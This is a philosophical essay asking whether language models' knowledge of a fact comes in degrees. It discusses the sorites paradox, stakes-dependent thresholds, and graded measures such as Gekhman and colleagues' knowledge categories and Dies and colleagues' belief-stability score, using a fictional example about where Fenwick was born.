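Applying the second statement a thousand times leads from the first statement to the third, which contradicts what we supposed. The argument also works backwards. If removing one passage never destroys knowledge, then a model trained on no passages about the fact still knows it. This is a version of the sorites paradox, which philosophers traditionally present with grains of sand and a heap.

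A single occurrence can sometimes change a model's answer, but this does not clearly refute the second statement. In the simple memory made by adding, the most probable answer changed from "Budapest" to "Szeged" at 50 occurrences. If the model draws answers at random, however, its chance of being right is 27% at 49 occurrences, 50% at 50 and 73% at 51. These steps are large, but none is obviously the start of knowledge. We can also restate the paradox with smaller steps, by asking whether raising the probability of "Szeged" by a thousandth of a percentage point could ever turn ignorance into knowledge.

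Timothy Williamson holds that vague words such as "heap" have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On this view the second statement is false, because there is some number, perhaps 212, such that a model trained on 212 occurrences of the fact doesn't know the birthplace and a model trained on 213 does. The way people use the word "know" fixes the number, but in too complicated a way for anyone to work it out. A developer could show what a commercial model trained on by publishing the training text, but nobody would be able to find the boundary even with every passage, weight and output probability.

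*Reductive views of knowledge and the small difference principle* raises a problem for any boundary on a graded scale. The principle, which the paper takes from Pautz, is that if two properties are almost the same in themselves and one matters in some way, the other should matter in a similar way. A model that met Fenwick's birthplace 212 times in training is almost the same in this respect as one that met it 213 times, so it would be strange if only the second were entitled to state where Fenwick was born. The paper treats this as a reason not to define knowledge by a graded property. Someone who accepts sharp boundaries could answer that hardly anything of importance changes at the boundary, and that knowing matters because models well above it are much more reliable than models well below it.

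Another reply is that some models in the series are borderline cases, so it is correct to say neither that they know the fact nor that they don't. One way to develop this reply is to consider every reasonable place to draw the line. Suppose that any line between 40 and 300 occurrences would be reasonable. A model with 10 occurrences is below every such line, so it doesn't know the fact, and a model with 1,000 is above all of them, so it does. A model with 100 is above some and below others, so it is borderline. The second statement in the argument is false, because every reasonable line has a model just below it that doesn't know the fact and another just above it that does. But no particular pair of models makes the statement false, because the pair depends on where the line is drawn.

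This reply fits Schwitzgebel's in-between cases of belief and Lai's comparison to red. An absolutist can accept it too, because it may be unclear whether a pan of water has started to boil even if boiling has no degrees. Its weakness is that the borderline cases need boundaries of their own. If 40 is the lowest reasonable line, then 39 occurrences fall clearly short of knowledge and 41 do not, so one occurrence has again made a difference. Defenders usually reply that it is also vague which cases are borderline. For someone testing models, the practical lesson is to report three groups instead of two and to accept that the edges of the middle group are partly a choice.

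### A line that depends on what is at stake

Some philosophers think that the amount of evidence a person needs in order to know something depends on what they are going to do with it. Fantl and McGrath (2007), in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, defend a view of this kind. Suppose someone saves $b$ by acting on an answer without checking it, if the answer is right, and loses $c$ if it is wrong. With probability $p$ of being right, acting is worthwhile when

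$$pb > (1-p)c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

In a quiz that awards a point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. A town engraving Fenwick's birthplace on a plaque might save £20 by not ordering a copy of her birth certificate, but lose £1,980 if it has to replace the plaque, so its threshold is 99%. If knowing a fact means having enough support to act on it, a model that is right 90% of the time would know the birthplace for the quiz but not for the plaque.

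Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues that interests can matter even when little money is involved. In one example, Anisa has read in a reliable history book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, which is true. She then plays a game in which she picks one of two sentences and wins $50 if she correctly says whether it is true. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four", and the blue one is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415". Anisa picks the blue sentence, says it is true and wins.

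Her choice seems irrational, because she took a small risk for no benefit. In the formula, $b$ is zero, so the threshold is 100%. Yet if she knew the date, she would also know that blue was as good as red. Weatherson concludes that she knew the date while reading but not while playing. He prefers this example to one in which a man accepts a bet on the date that would give an infant a second of joy if he is right and condemn humanity to eternal torment if he is wrong. Other theories can more easily explain what is wrong with taking that bet.

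The alternatives are awkward too. One is that Anisa never knew the date, which would mean that people learn very little from reliable books. Another is that her choice was rational after all. The third, which Weatherson thinks is the majority view, is that she knew the date throughout but was still wrong to rely on it. Those who hold this view have to explain why it is irrational to make a choice that one knows will turn out as well as any other. Weatherson's own view has the odd consequence that offering someone a bet can destroy their knowledge, and withdrawing the offer can presumably restore it.

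In Weatherson's theory, the interests that count are those of the person whose knowledge is in question. Model 1,000 has nothing to gain from a quiz or a plaque, so we can't use the theory to find its threshold. If we used the asker's interests instead, the model could both know and not know the answer when a quiz player and the town's engraver asked it the same question at the same moment. We could avoid this contradiction by saying that "knows" sets a different standard when the engraver uses it, but that is contextualism, which Stanley's evidence from grammar was meant to undermine.

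The stakes of a decision do solve a practical version of the sorites paradox. The engraver can use a 99% probability that the answer is right as the threshold for deciding whether to order the birth certificate. But the number of times the fact appeared in training is only a rough guide to that probability.

### Four things that vary by degree

Gradualists have to say what knowledge has degrees of, and for a language model there are at least four candidates. One is the strength of the trace, meaning how far training on the fact has raised the score of the right answer. Another is the chance that the model answers correctly. A model can also answer a wider or narrower range of questions about the fact, and it can hold to its answer more or less firmly when a user objects. These are invented figures for two models, A and B, that have both trained on passages about Fenwick's birthplace:

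| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Points that training added to the score of "Szeged" | 8 | 3 |
| Right answers to "Where was Fenwick born?" | 27% | 88% |
| Kinds of question that it usually gets right, out of ten | 6 | 4 |
| Right answers that it keeps after three objections | 40% | 90% |

Model A has the stronger trace but gives worse answers because, before training on the passages, it scored "Budapest" much further above "Szeged" than Model B did. Model A's gap was 9 points, so a gain of 8 leaves "Szeged" 1 point behind. Model B's gap was only 1 point, so a gain of 3 puts "Szeged" 2 points ahead. If these two cities are the only possible answers, softmax converts the final gaps into the percentages in the table.

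Model A might handle more kinds of question because its training passages varied more in wording. Some questions may also supply enough context to bring out an answer that the plain question doesn't. Model B might keep its answers when challenged because its developer trained it to do so in general, in which case it would be just as likely to keep a wrong answer.

So neither model knows the fact better overall. We could add up the four figures, but the total would depend on how we weighted them, and nothing in the models determines the weights. Someone who thinks knowledge is all or nothing can accept every number in the table as a degree of something other than knowledge, but someone who thinks knowledge comes in degrees has to choose one of the four figures or explain how they combine.

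### Measures with more than two values

Gekhman and colleagues took a step away from a yes-or-no test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked a model each question several times, with different sample questions and answers in the prompt. Let $P_0$ be the share of right answers when the model always gives its most probable output, and $P_T$ the share when it draws its output at random. They sorted facts into four categories:

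| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| Highly known | $P_0 = 1$ |
| Maybe known | $0 < P_0 < 1$ |
| Weakly known | $P_0 = 0$ and $P_T > 0$ |
| Unknown | $P_0 = 0$ and $P_T = 0$ |

The categories were useful for studying fine-tuning. The model was slow to learn new facts, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before.

The four categories can separate models with the same success rate. The two versions of Model 10 are both right three times in eight when they draw answers at random. But Fenwick's birthplace counts as highly known for the version whose most probable answer is Szeged, and only weakly known for the version whose most probable answer is Budapest.

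A yes-or-no answer requires merging categories. If only "highly known" facts count as known, a fact that the model gets wrong on one unhelpful prompt is grouped with facts that never appeared in its training data. Counting everything above "unknown" lets lucky guesses pass as knowledge. A model that guesses birthdays evenly over the year has about a 35% chance of giving the right date at least once in 160 tries, and one correct guess would make Fenwick's birthday "weakly known" to Model 0.

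The measure that Gekhman and colleagues introduced in 2025, the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher than a wrong one, is finer still. For a question with one right answer and $m$ wrong ones, $r$ of which score higher than the right one, it comes to

$$K = 1 - \frac{r}{m}$$

The natural yes-or-no version counts a fact as known only if $K = 1$. If 99 of 100 wrong answers score below "Szeged" and only "Budapest" scores above it, $K$ is 0.99, but the yes-or-no version groups this model with one that ranks "Szeged" last. It also gets harder to pass as researchers add wrong answers, even if the model stays the same. $K$ itself also loses information because it uses only the order of the scores. A model that gives Szeged 30% and Budapest 29% can have the same $K$ as a model that gives Szeged 99%.

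Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, designed a measure of whether a model would keep its answer if it took other claims into account, which neither measure above tests. Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable than its belief about Paris. The researchers adapted a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, in which a stable belief stays probable when one assumes any other statement one doesn't reject.

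They define the stability of a believed statement $P$ as

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X}$$

Here $X$ contains every other statement in the test that the model doesn't disbelieve, and $\Pr(P \mid x)$ is the probability of $P$ assuming $x$ is true. To find out what a model believes, the researchers trained probes on its internal activity to sort statements into true, false and neither. The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements classed as believed. The researchers applied a similar probe to sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$" to get the conditional probabilities.

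They tested 12 models, with 3 billion to 72 billion weights, on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. Larger models were not consistently more stable. The probability of a statement on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, and the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. That could reflect the models' beliefs, or the statements and probes, which were the same for every model.

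Dies and colleagues also paired statements that a model believed about equally strongly but that differed in stability, and challenged the model three times on each. In each subject area, the confidence of 10 of the 12 models moved more, on average, for the less stable statements. The effect was small, typically between one and three percentage points, and in 24 of the 36 combinations of model and subject the margin of error included zero. The test also counted increases in confidence as well as decreases. The results are some evidence, but not strong evidence, that stability predicts resistance to challenge.

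The numerical values also depend heavily on the method. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked the statements similarly but moved most values close to 1. The estimates almost never obeyed the laws of probability exactly, though adjustments averaging about 2 to 6 percentage points would usually have corrected them. A stability of 0.88 is therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with other values from the same probe.

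Leitgeb's original notion is yes-or-no, and a belief counts as stable only if $\gamma = 1$. This treats a belief overturned by one assumption the same as a belief overturned by all of them. Suppose each of 2,000 assumptions independently has a 0.1% chance of overturning a belief. The average stability is 0.999, but only about 14% of such beliefs would pass the strict test. Some failures are also reasonable. If a model hasn't ruled out that Fenwick was born in Budapest, it should become less confident in Szeged when it assumes she was born in Budapest. High stability isn't always good either, because a false belief that no assumption overturned would also score 1.

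### A new concept for machines

Since these quantities can vary independently in models, one proposal is to keep the ordinary concept of knowledge for people and design a new one for machines. Philosophers call this deliberate redesign of concepts conceptual engineering. When we say that a colleague knows where Fenwick was born, we expect her to understand the question when it is reworded, to name Fenwick if someone asks for a hydrologist from Szeged, and to stand by her answer. In people these abilities usually go together. A model may have one without the others, so saying that it "knows" a fact can lead people to expect abilities it lacks.

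An engineered concept of knowledge could drop belief and justification, which are hard to apply to models, and use quantities that researchers can measure. A developer might then replace a yes-or-no verdict on Model 10 with a report that it recalls the birthplace on 38% of tries and in three of ten wordings, never answers the reversed question, and usually withdraws its answer when challenged. Such a report would allow for degrees without settling whether ordinary knowledge comes in degrees.

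The new concept could draw on an existing one. Budding argues that tacit knowledge, which philosophers defined long before chatbots existed, can serve as a framework for describing, explaining and altering what models do. Researchers who use it can look for a common mechanism behind a model's various answers. But finding that mechanism wouldn't show much about how often it produces the right answer, or how firmly the model holds to that answer, so tacit knowledge couldn't replace all the other measures.

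There is also a case for keeping the ordinary meaning of "know". People use the word partly to say whose answers they can rely on, and they increasingly have to choose between asking a person and asking a chatbot. If "know" meant one thing for archivists and another for models, saying that an archivist and a chatbot both know something wouldn't help anyone decide whom to ask. The special definitions researchers have already tried tend to cause confusion. Under the 2019 definition, a model knew a fact if it filled in one blank correctly, but a reader who saw that a model "knows" thousands of facts would naturally take it to mean more.

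When someone can recognise an old telephone number but not recall it, we can say exactly that without inventing a new concept, and we use "know" when the details don't matter. Engineers can still measure what they need to, using terms such as recall and stability that don't imply more than the tests support. The town that wants to engrave a plaque will still ask whether the chatbot knows where Fenwick was born, and for that purpose, a chatbot that answers correctly in 38% of tries doesn't know.
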